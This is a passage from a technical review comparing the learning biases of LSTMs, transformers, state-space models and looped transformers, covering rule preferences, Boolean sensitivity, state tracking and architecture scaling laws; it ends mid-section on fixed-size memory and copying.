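Counting the seeds for which a network follows a rule perfectly gives no information about networks that follow it imperfectly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also calculate a description length, which is small if a network easily predicts the rule's outputs.

Imagine a sender who wants to transmit these outputs to a receiver who knows only the inputs. Both have identical copies of the network, already trained on the original examples. If the network gives the first output a probability of p, an efficient code can transmit it in −ln p nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Sender and receiver then add this example to their training data, retrain the network from the same starting weights, and continue with the next output. The total cost is

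L = −Σ ln pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ),

where yₜ is the rule's output for the new input xₜ, and pₜ₋₁ is its probability according to the network trained on everything sent before. The cost of the original examples is the same for every rule, so it drops out of the comparison. The network is biased towards the rule with the smallest L.

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 to successive outputs that follow the counting rule, as it is shown more of them. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.05, which add up to about 1 nat. If it assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.6 to outputs that follow the memorising rule, the total is 4.61 + 1.61 + 0.51, or about 6.7 nats. The network is biased towards counting because that rule has the lower total.

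Description lengths reveal preferences that the percentages don't show. Only 5 per cent of LSTMs without attention always chose the middle symbol of the nested strings, but the description length for that rule is 31 nats, compared with 62 for the linear rule, so these networks favour it. For "thrice", an appendix gives 0 instead of 82 per cent for transformers in what seems to be the same setting. The description lengths are identical in both places, at 6 nats for memorising and 148 for the compositional rule, so transformers favour memorising whichever percentage is correct.

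Description length measures how simple a rule is for a particular learner. It can rank rules for any network, but it doesn't explain why a rule is simple for an LSTM and complex for a transformer.

### Changing the settings

Kharitonov and Chaabouni then varied the number of layers, the size of the hidden layers and the size of the vectors that represent symbols. The preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 settings, but the strength of the preference changed more often. With ten layers, for instance, only 6 per cent of LSTMs without attention counted perfectly.

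Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a large effect on LSTMs. The main experiments used a rate of 50 per cent. Without dropout, none of the LSTMs lacking attention counted perfectly, and memorising had the smaller description length. CNNs and transformers kept their preferences in the first three tasks at every dropout rate. This suggests that the LSTM's tendency to count comes from both the architecture and the training method.

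The results for "thrice" were the least stable. When the symbol vectors had 64 numbers instead of 16, 95 per cent of LSTMs followed the compositional rule. With 256 numbers, the description length favoured that rule even for transformers, although only 10 per cent of them followed it perfectly. The description length also favoured the compositional rule for every architecture on SCAN, a larger benchmark in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Transformers therefore have no general bias towards memorising.

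### Hierarchical and linear rules in syntax

Turning English statements into questions is a more natural test of whether a network learns a hierarchical or a linear rule. "My dogs do run" becomes "Do my dogs run?" whether the network moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, which is a linear rule, or the main clause's auxiliary, which is a hierarchical one. The rules produce different questions from "My dogs that don't bark do run". The hierarchical rule gives "Do my dogs that don't bark run?", and the linear one gives "Don't my dogs that bark do run?" McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, left such questions out of the training data and then tested networks on them. Their main score is the percentage of questions that start with the main clause's auxiliary.

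LSTMs nearly always followed the linear rule, with median scores between 1 and 5 per cent over 100 seeds, depending on the type of attention. The GRU, a similar recurrent network with fewer gates, scored 78 per cent with one type of attention. This is partly because a GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, while those of an LSTM can grow without limit. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's memory, its score with the same type of attention rose from 5 to 43 per cent. When they removed the bound from the GRU, its score fell from 78 to 54 per cent. They suggest that an unbounded memory makes it easier to count words, and so to learn rules about position. This fits the experiments with a's and b's, in which LSTMs readily learned to count.

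A network's preference for one rule on a single task is weak evidence of a general bias. In a second task, networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The correct, hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". All the ordinary recurrent networks that learned the training task followed the linear rule, including the GRU that had scored 78 per cent on questions. Only a network whose connections followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree used the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

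Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, added transformers and two more tasks. On questions, the transformers' median score was 0.03 per cent, with almost no variation between seeds. In a pronoun task, networks had to determine who "himself" refers to in "The boy by the king sees himself". LSTMs without attention gave the hierarchical answer, the boy, in a median of 65.8 per cent of cases. Transformers, by contrast, nearly always followed the linear rule and chose the king.

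But the transformer's preference changes with longer training and with a different training objective. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training long after accuracy on in-distribution sentences had levelled off. Mean accuracy on new kinds of sentence reached about 80 per cent. Earlier studies, in which training ended too early to show the change, had reported less than 20 per cent on the same data sets. Networks with an intermediate number of layers generalised hierarchically more often than very shallow or very deep ones.

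Murty and colleagues had also trained their transformers as language models, which predict every word of the statement and the question, while Petty and Frank's transformers learned to predict only the output. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives and found that only language modelling led to hierarchical generalisation on all five of their tasks. On questions, language modelling averaged about 75 per cent, while networks trained with the other objectives averaged no more than 60 per cent at any size tested. Like the transformer, a GRU generalised hierarchically when trained as a language model but not when trained to predict only the output. On this task, the objective affected the choice of rule more than the difference between the two architectures did.

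Ahuja and colleagues propose an explanation based on simplicity. A language model has to predict whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar may be the simplest description of all of them, even though moving the first auxiliary looks simpler than finding the main clause. The team compared hierarchical and linear grammars by weighing each grammar's simplicity against its fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the better balance, but failed to in a case where the linear grammar did.

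The rule a network ends up following doesn't entirely replace the other one. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that scored 30 per cent on questions and removed some of its attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. One set of remaining heads followed the hierarchical rule and scored 100 per cent, and another followed the linear rule and scored 0. Both subnetworks could still be found late in training. When the training data included examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, the linear subnetwork never formed.

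More recent results are also mixed. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks and transformers as language models, each with about 200,000 weights. Only transformers learned the in-distribution tasks well, so the results can't be used to compare the biases of successful LSTMs and successful transformers. DuSell and Cotterell think the recurrent networks failed because they had to compress the input into a fixed-size memory. The ordinary transformer tended to follow the hierarchical rule for German questions and for turning active sentences into passive ones, but the linear rule for verb agreement. On English questions, it usually chose the right first word but was more likely to complete the whole sentence by the linear rule. Adding a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, strengthened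 the tendency to follow hierarchical rules.

### Why nested strings gave a different result

The syntax experiments seem to conflict with the nested-string results, where both LSTMs and transformers preferred the hierarchical rule without being language models. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute their disagreement with McCoy and colleagues to the latter's dropout rate of only 10 per cent. This may partly explain the LSTM results, since LSTMs had no clear preference on the nested strings without dropout. It explains the transformer results less well, since transformers preferred the hierarchical rule, which picks the middle symbol, at every rate tested, and all of them followed it perfectly at 20 per cent.

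A difference between the tasks may matter more. A network can solve the nested task without using nesting, or even the order of the symbols. In aaaabaaaa, the middle symbol is also the least frequent, and aaaaaaaaa contains only one kind of symbol, so the rule "output the rarest symbol present" agrees with the hierarchical rule on every test string. Attention can easily combine information from all positions to estimate which symbol is rarer. No such shortcut finds the main clause's auxiliary in a sentence, so a transformer with the same bias can pass the nested test and fail the auxiliary test.

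### Sensitive and sparse functions

Sensitivity can be measured for any function of bits, which avoids having to choose between two hand-picked rules. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. For example, the majority function of three bits gives 1 if at least two bits are 1. At 110, flipping either of the first two bits changes the output, but flipping the third doesn't, so the sensitivity is 2. At 111 it is 0. Six of the eight inputs have sensitivity 2 and the other two have 0, so the average is 1.5. Copying the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Parity, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd, has the maximum of 3, because every flip changes it.

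*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares the sensitivity of the functions that transformers and LSTMs compute with random weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly from a wide range, transformers computed functions of low sensitivity far more often than LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, both had low sensitivity, but transformers still had less.

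The difference persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures, with similar numbers of weights, on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Such labels favour no rule, so any pattern in the outputs for other strings must come from the learner. In both architectures, the learned functions became more sensitive until they fitted all the labels, but the transformers' final functions were much less sensitive.

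Whether this bias helps a network generalise depends on the task. A sparse function depends on only a few of its input bits, so its average sensitivity is low. When 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, transformers learned several sparse functions almost perfectly, whereas LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new inputs. LSTMs do well on parity over all the bits, but transformers struggle.

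Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the transformer's difficulty through its parameter-function map. Attention can average over all n positions of an input, so with moderate weights a single bit has only a small influence on the result. To compute parity, the network has to amplify that influence. Layer normalisation can do this. If two values are 0.01 and −0.01, dividing them by their spread of 0.01 turns them into 1 and −1, a hundredfold increase. Hahn and Rofin prove that

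C · (average squared amplification) ≥ s(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where s(f) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads per layer, and C grows with the size of the weights. For inputs of 10,000 bits, the first term on the right is about 33 for parity, 0.26 for majority and 0.003 for copying the first bit. Only for parity does it keep growing with the length of the input, so the network needs ever larger weights or ever more amplification.

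Strong amplification also magnifies small errors in the weights. In a second theorem, Hahn and Rofin shift all the weights by a tiny amount in a random direction. For a function whose outputs are 1 and −1, the average squared change in the output on very long inputs is at least about s(f)/n, provided the network is wide enough for its depth. This bound is 1 for parity and approaches 0 for majority. So although a transformer can compute parity, almost any small change to its weights makes it fail on long inputs. Gradient descent has difficulty finding such isolated settings, and random weights will rarely land on them. The theorem thus explains a bias of the parameter-function map from the architecture itself, while most experiments only measure such a bias. But it applies to long inputs, and the effect disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps.

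Low sensitivity might also explain why transformers memorised in the counting task, since a constant output doesn't depend on the input. But CNNs memorised too, and Hahn and Rofin's proof doesn't cover them.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that when the noise is in the inputs rather than the labels, LSTMs generally fail to learn Boolean functions, while transformers learn some but not others. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to the same bias toward low-sensitivity functions that helps them learn sparse functions despite wrong labels.

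## Recurrence and attention in tracking a changing state

State tracking means working out what state something is in after a series of changes. The smallest example is parity, which LSTMs learn well and transformers struggle with. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare parity to a light switch. A 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone, so the parity of the string gives the switch's final position. Following the pieces in a chess game, the variables in a program or the objects that people exchange in a story is the same kind of problem with more possible states.

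Such changes often form a group. This is a set of operations in which any two in succession amount to a single operation from the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation has another that undoes it. After the updates g₁, g₂ and so on, the state is their running product

sₖ = g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ … ∘ gₖ,

where ∘ combines two updates into one. For parity, ∘ is addition modulo 2. In addition modulo 5, it adds two numbers between 0 and 4 and takes the remainder after division by 5, so 3 ∘ 4 is 2.

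### Step by step or in parallel

A recurrent network can compute this product by updating its state with each input. Given the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, its state goes through 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the parity is 1. Given the numbers 3, 4, 2, 4 modulo 5, its state goes through 3, 2, 4 and 3. The rule is the same at every step. For addition modulo 5, it consists of 25 additions, one for each pair of state and input, and a network that has learned them can process a sequence of any length as long as its state stays accurate.

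A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no state that passes from one position to the next within a layer, but it can combine the numbers in parallel. The first round adds neighbouring pairs modulo 5, so 3 and 4 give 2, while 2 and 4 give 1. The second round adds these results to get 3, the same answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the first round gives 1 and 0, and the second gives 1. Each round halves the number of items, so 20 numbers take five rounds and 1,000 take ten. When the order of the updates doesn't matter, attention can average them instead. The average of the four bits is 3/4, and multiplying by the length gives three ones, an odd number.

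Neither parallel method extends easily to longer inputs, because pairwise addition needs more rounds and averaging requires distinguishing fractions that are closer together. A transformer can therefore be perfect at the lengths it was trained on and fail at longer ones. Most early evidence about state tracking came from tests of length generalisation, the ability to give correct answers on sequences longer than any in the training data.

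Delétang and colleagues tested networks on tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. Transformers failed to generalise to longer inputs. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, showed that transformers can solve state-tracking tasks on inputs of familiar length by using parallel shortcuts, similar to adding a list of numbers in pairs. In 2023 the same group reported that transformers make rare errors on flip-flop sequences, which contain instructions to store a bit, ignore a bit or output the last bit stored. An LSTM's gates suit this task because they can keep the old memory at "ignore" and replace it at "store". Attention has to pick out the latest "store" from all earlier positions, and any weight it gives to the others disturbs the answer.

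### How many examples each architecture needs

Failures on longer sequences may not matter if the training data include every length that a network will be given. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, therefore measured how much data each architecture needs when training and test sequences come from the same source. They carried out over 200,000 training runs, mainly on addition modulo m, with m between 2 and 100 and maximum lengths between 5 and 30.

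The comparison covers a six-layer transformer based on GPT-2, a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer dense SSM. At each step, the dense SSM multiplies its whole state by a matrix that depends on the current input. The transformer and the LSTM each have about 4.7 million weights, excluding embeddings and biases, so neither has an advantage in size.

Their measure, N*, is the smallest number of training examples with which a network learns the task. For each number they tested, they trained up to 15 networks, using three learning rates and five seeds, and counted the number as sufficient if at least one network reached a validation loss below 0.0001. They started with a large number, reduced it until training failed, then located the threshold by binary search. N* therefore describes the best of up to 15 runs rather than a typical run, and small differences in it mean little.

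The training examples came in three formats. For example, the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has partial sums 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0 modulo 5. Under outcome supervision, the network learns to output only the final 0. Under chain-of-thought supervision, it reads the whole input and then writes out all five partial sums. Under aligned chain-of-thought supervision, it outputs each partial sum as soon as it has read the corresponding number.

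The table gives N* for parity, with lengths spread evenly from 2 to 20.

| What the network learns to output | Transformer | LSTM | Dense SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Steps after the input | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Steps aligned with the input | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

With final answers only, the recurrent networks need a few dozen examples, while the transformer fails even with the largest training set. When the steps are written after the input, the transformer needs fewer examples than the recurrent networks. The format also matters more as the number of states grows. For addition modulo 5 at the same lengths, the transformer needs about 1,700 examples with steps after the input and about 2 million with aligned steps. The LSTM needs about 68,000 with steps after the input and about 80 with aligned steps. The dense SSM does not learn from steps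 after the input, but needs only ten examples with aligned steps.

Ten is less surprising given that the sequences have 11 numbers on average. Ten of them contain about 100 additions, so each of the 25 possible additions appears about four times. The recurrent network receives the answer to each addition just as it updates its state. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to learn a reusable step an "induction bias", by analogy with mathematical induction, where a proof for one step extends to all later ones. A recurrent network has this bias because its next output depends on the past only through its current state. A transformer can look at the whole past again at every position, so it doesn't have to update a state as soon as new information arrives.

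Placing the steps after the input suits a transformer because it can attend to the partial sum it has just written and needs only one more addition to get the next. When the steps are aligned with the input, it has to compute every partial sum from the original numbers in a single pass through its layers. For a recurrent network, placing the steps after the input turns the task into one of recall, since it must retrieve the first number from its fixed-size state after reading the last.

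Recurrent networks can still fail at this task. When trained only on final answers, the LSTM learned addition modulo 5 for lengths up to 10 but not up to 20, whereas the dense SSM learned it for lengths up to 30 from about 1,100 examples. The transformer learned it only up to length 5, and did not learn addition with a modulus of 10 or more at any length tested. Smaller versions of the LSTM and the transformer showed similar trends.

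These failures come from training rather than from a limit on what the transformer can compute. With aligned steps, the same six-layer transformer learned the parity of up to 20 bits. The last step in that format is the final answer, so suitable weights exist at these lengths, but training on final answers alone did not produce them. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's result that the weights with which a transformer computes parity are isolated and hard to find.

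### Sharing what is learned across lengths

A network that has learned a reusable step should be able to apply what it learns from short sequences to long ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by comparing two costs. They trained a separate network for each length from 2 to L and added up the number of examples needed, then trained one network on all lengths together. The sharing factor is

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint.

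If κ is well above 1, data from one length help with the others. If it is about 1, the single network seems to learn each length separately. If it is below 1, combining the lengths makes learning harder.

For addition modulo 5, a transformer with steps after the input needs only about 30 examples to learn a single length, whether 5, 10 or 20. Nine separate networks for lengths 2 to 10 should therefore need about 270 examples in total, but a single network for all nine lengths needs about 1,100. The exact ratio of the first total to the second, κ, is 0.28. This is the lowest value that Ebrahimi and colleagues highlight for this task, even though the transformer learns most easily in this format. Its κ was about 1 or less in the other two formats, final answers and aligned steps. The LSTM and the dense SSM had values far above 1 in those two formats and about 1 with steps after the input.

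The pattern was much the same for sequences of permutations of five objects, where the order of the updates matters. These are the values of κ.

| What the network learns to output | Transformer | LSTM | Dense SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1.34 | 298.38 | 42.97 |
| Steps after the input | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Steps aligned with the input | 0.78 | 4.55 | 8.76 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues think that κ falls below 1 because solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity. The low value with steps after the input may have a simpler cause. When every input has 20 numbers, the number needed for each step is always the same distance back, but when lengths vary, the transformer has to learn how that distance depends on the length. Transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, which encode positions differently from GPT-2, showed similar patterns, so the effect isn't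 peculiar to GPT-2's design.

The experiments with Mamba show that knowing an architecture is recurrent is not enough to predict its results. With final answers or aligned steps, a six-layer Mamba shared slightly more across lengths than the transformer, but far less than the LSTM and the dense SSM. With steps after the input, its κ was well below 1, like the transformer's.

Another version of the experiment gives stronger evidence, because its training set starts with the shortest sequences and adds longer ones only when those run out. With steps after the input, the transformer needed about 2.4 million examples to learn addition modulo 5 for all lengths up to 10. There are 2,441,400 sequences of two to nine numbers modulo 5, so it seems to have failed until the training set reached sequences of ten numbers. Similarly, it needed about a million examples to learn parity up to length 20, and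 there are 1,048,572 shorter sequences. With aligned steps, the LSTM learned addition modulo 5 up to length 10 from 148 examples and the dense SSM from 26, so the LSTM cannot have seen a sequence longer than four numbers, or the dense SSM one longer than three.

The architectures therefore behave differently on unfamiliar lengths and, as far as κ can show, learn different algorithms. Across the experiments, length generalisation accompanied high sharing factors but not low ones. Training data also matter for recurrent networks. Dense SSMs that had learned addition modulo 5 from final answers at a single length of 5 or 10 failed on longer sequences, while those trained on a mixture of lengths succeeded. Training on a single length does not require the network to have a correct answer ready at any other point in the sequence.

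### What state-space models can and cannot express

Mamba resembles a transformer here because its state update is too simple. Merrill and colleagues write the update of an SSM as

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

where hᵢ is the state after the input xᵢ. Starting from zero, the state after three inputs is A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃. Each input thus contributes separately, multiplied by the matrices of all later steps. In S4, an older SSM, the matrix A is the same at every step, so the products are just powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, which means that it only rescales each number in the state. A product of many such matrices is a list of ordinary products of numbers.

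Both kinds of product are easy to compute in parallel. Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba, computing with a realistic number of digits, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, as others had already shown for transformers. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows only as a power of the length. Some gates may check whether at least k of their inputs are 1.

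Tracking permutations of five objects is probably outside this class. The order of permutations matters. If we start with A, B, C, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives B, C, A, but making the same swaps in reverse order gives C, A, B. Tracking can still be easy if the group of permutations is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into parts where order doesn't matter. The group of permutations of five objects is not solvable, and tracking them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains this one. Most specialists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer, S4 or Mamba with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

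The same limit applies to chess if the notation gives only each move's starting and target squares, because a player can swap two pieces with a fixed series of moves. The usual notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier. Merrill and colleagues make the same point about stories in which people exchange objects, which are hard in this sense when told in some ways but not in others.

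Parity is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not exclude it, but Mamba's update rules out the most obvious way to compute it. That method keeps a single number in the state and multiplies it by −1 whenever the network reads a 1, so that the sign records the parity. With real-valued parameters, Mamba's multipliers are exponentials of real numbers, which are always positive, so they can't change the sign. Mamba would have to combine several layers or use some other method.

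Merrill and colleagues describe two changes that remove the limit. The first applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which turns the SSM into an ordinary recurrent network and loses the fast parallel training that makes SSMs attractive. Mamba's own nonlinear functions act between layers, outside the state update. The second change lets the input determine a full matrix A instead of a diagonal one. For the light switch, the state could be (1, 0) for off and (0, 1) for on. Reading a 1 multiplies the state by the matrix that swaps its two entries, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. Larger such matrices can represent any permutation, or the steps of any machine with a fixed number of states. Training stays parallel because a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. The dense SSM in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments uses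 this kind of update.

To test these predictions, Merrill and colleagues trained networks on sequences from three groups with 60 elements each. The first is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The second is a solvable group where order does matter, and the third consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The networks had to output the product of all the elements so far at each position. The researchers measured the fewest layers needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on full sequences.

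An ordinary recurrent network and an SSM with full input-dependent matrices needed only one layer for every group and every length tested. For both groups where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. The transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

The theorem predicts this result for the permutations but not for the solvable group, since that problem is in TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures may be able to express only part of TC⁰, or that they may be able to express a solution that works at every length but training can't find it. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

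A limit on what an architecture can express applies whatever the data and training method. But Merrill and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't prevent a network with enough layers from tracking five objects through 20 swaps. At practical lengths, a network is often limited more by what training finds than by what its architecture can express, as when the transformer failed to learn parity from final answers. Such a failure can disappear when the data include intermediate steps.

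### Adding recurrence to transformers

A transformer can also be made recurrent in depth by applying the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole sequence. This looped transformer can use more passes for harder inputs. Merrill and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, so it does not apply when the number of passes grows with the input. Using the same weights in every pass also favors learning one reusable step.

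*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. Each problem is a network of variables, some with given values and the rest computed from other variables by addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 23. For example, multiplying 6 by 14 gives 15, the remainder when 84 is divided by 23. Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. They counted an answer as correct only if every variable had the right value.

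Ordinary transformers that had to give all the values at once failed on all but small problems, even within the training range. Adding recurrence, by looping the transformer for a fixed number of passes, helped only slightly. Writing out the steps helped much more. Transformers that did this were nearly perfect up to 32 variables and remained so up to about 40, but then deteriorated quickly.

The large improvement came from two further mechanisms. The number of passes grew with the depth of the problem, meaning the length of its longest chain of dependencies, and the training included a target for every pass. The network's internal state had to encode the given values correctly after the first pass, the values that depend directly on them as well after the second, and so on. With these additions, the looped transformer did better than the one that wrote out its steps, but its accuracy still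 declined slowly as the problems grew.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that build up from pass to pass. If a stored value drifts by 0.1 on every pass, it is off by a whole unit after ten. Rounding it to the nearest whole number after each pass would remove the error before it could grow. Their third mechanism similarly converts the network's internal state after each pass into discrete symbols, including one of the 23 possible values for each variable, and uses these symbols as the input to the next pass. The fourth mechanism corrupts some of the values during training so that the network learns to correct mistakes. With all four mechanisms, the looped transformer was almost perfect on problems with 128 variables, four times as many as in training.

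The architecture accounts for only part of this striking change in out-of-distribution behaviour. Altabaa and colleagues chose the algorithm the network should learn, trained each pass to carry out one step of it, and designed the discrete symbols for this particular task. They also added the mechanisms one at a time to a looped network, so their comparison doesn't show how a transformer without loops would do with the same internal-state targets. An LSTM or a dense SSM can learn a reusable step for parity from final answers alone, but in these experiments the looped transformer learned a step that kept working only when training specified what each step should compute.

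## Architecture differences in language models at scale

The differences in state tracking and rule learning were found in small networks trained on artificial tasks. They could shrink in a language model with billions of weights, because it has spare capacity and because a large corpus fits fewer rules than a handful of strings does. They could also persist without much affecting the score developers usually use to compare language models.

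That score is the loss on new text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always assigns the correct token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

### Constants and exponents

As models grow, their loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

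L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α),

where C is the compute, the number of weights or the amount of data. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C,

which is a straight line with slope −α.

If two architectures have the same floor and exponent but different constants, their lines are parallel, and the worse one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss. With an α of 0.05, an architecture whose constant is 5 per cent higher needs 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times as much compute at every scale. This would be universality at the level of performance, because architecture would affect only how much compute is needed to reach a given loss. If the exponents differ, the multiple changes with scale. Suppose two architectures with exponents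 of 0.05 and 0.04 reach the same loss with the same amount of compute. If the first then gets 1,000 times that amount, the second needs about 5,600 times the original amount to match it.

Architectures could share an exponent because they train on the same data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text sampled from increasingly simple language models, ending with one that uses only the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. The exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. But the data may not be the only influence. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that both the form of a scaling law and its fitted coefficients may depend on the type of architecture.

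### The LSTM falls behind on later tokens

The best-known early evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020). They found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss if the number of weights, excluding embeddings, stays the same. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell in parallel with loss on text like the training data, and did not depend on depth. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which holds regardless of most details of a gas's molecules. They said they did not know which of their results were universal and which depended on the structure of language.

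Replacing the transformer with an LSTM made more difference than changing the transformer's shape. With the same data and context of 1,024 tokens, LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones, where a prediction can draw on a long stretch of earlier text. A transformer's loss keeps falling with position in the passage, roughly as a power law, so it continues to benefit from more context.

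More recent fits suggest that the LSTM differs in its exponent too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports exponents of 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for an older one and 0.067 for an LSTM. When the modern transformer's compute grows tenfold, the older one's must grow about 11-fold to keep pace, and the LSTM's about 24-fold. The gap between the two transformers is therefore nearly a constant factor, while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. However, this LSTM had only one layer, and its results fit a power law less closely, so the figures are weak evidence about deep LSTMs.

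### Ten architectures at several sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures by training over 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. Most were variants of the transformer, some were convolutional, and none was an LSTM or an SSM. For each architecture, they fitted a line to performance against compute. A steeper slope means that the model gains more from scale. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54. Variants that left attention mostly intact had similar slopes, such as 0.49 for one with gated units. Lightweight convolutions had a slope of 0.32, and the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute, had a slope of 0.25.

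At the smallest size, the lightweight convolutional model had a loss of 2.50 and the transformer 2.47, with almost the same compute per step. At the largest size, the convolutional model had a loss of 1.75 and the transformer 1.49, even though the convolutional model used somewhat more compute. A comparison at one small size would have suggested that the choice of architecture hardly matters.

The models were also trained further on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and on SQuAD, which tests understanding with questions about a given paragraph. Three of the models happened to have the same loss before this stage.

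| Network | Weights | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the encoder. The MLP-Mixer's encoder combines positions with learned weights instead of attention. Convolutional models do badly on SuperGLUE, and Tay and colleagues suggest this is because its tasks generally require the encoder to relate separate parts of the input, such as two sentences. The same explanation may apply to the Mixer, since its weights for combining positions do not depend on the content of the sentences.

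The comparison probably favours the standard transformer. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, with a recipe close to that of T5, an earlier transformer. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled the largest of their Switch Transformers poorly. Better settings might change the slopes, but they would not easily account for a 19-point gap on SuperGLUE between networks with equal loss.

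### A modern LSTM

The LSTM's poor results in 2020 do not extend to every recurrent design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a training sequence in parallel. The 672 training runs covered models with 80 million to 7 billion weights and 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Both architectures used the same data and training recipe, with a context of 8,192 tokens in the main experiments.

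The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested, across a range of almost five orders of magnitude. At the best model size for each budget, models of both architectures fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of weights. The xLSTM did better because the same compute could train a larger model. In attention, every token interacts with every earlier one, so the compute required grows with the square of the context length, while for recurrence it grows in proportion to the length. The compute saved can go into more or wider layers.

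This is strong evidence for universality in performance, at least between these two designs. The result depends on context length because, with longer contexts, a transformer uses more of its compute for attention and its best size shrinks, while the best size of an xLSTM stays about the same.

Beck and colleagues, who include the xLSTM's developers, derived the shared recipe from one made for a 7-billion-weight xLSTM. The transformers follow Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, so the comparison does not cover forms of attention that need less computation. Independent runs with a recipe tuned for each architecture would show how much of the lead remains. The shared line describes only loss, which was a poor predictor of other abilities in Tay and colleagues' experiments.

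### What a fixed-size memory can hold

The difference between recurrence and attention in the ability to copy text can be calculated. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) consider any model that reads a string into a fixed-size memory and then has to write the string out again. LSTMs, the xLSTM and Mamba are all such models.

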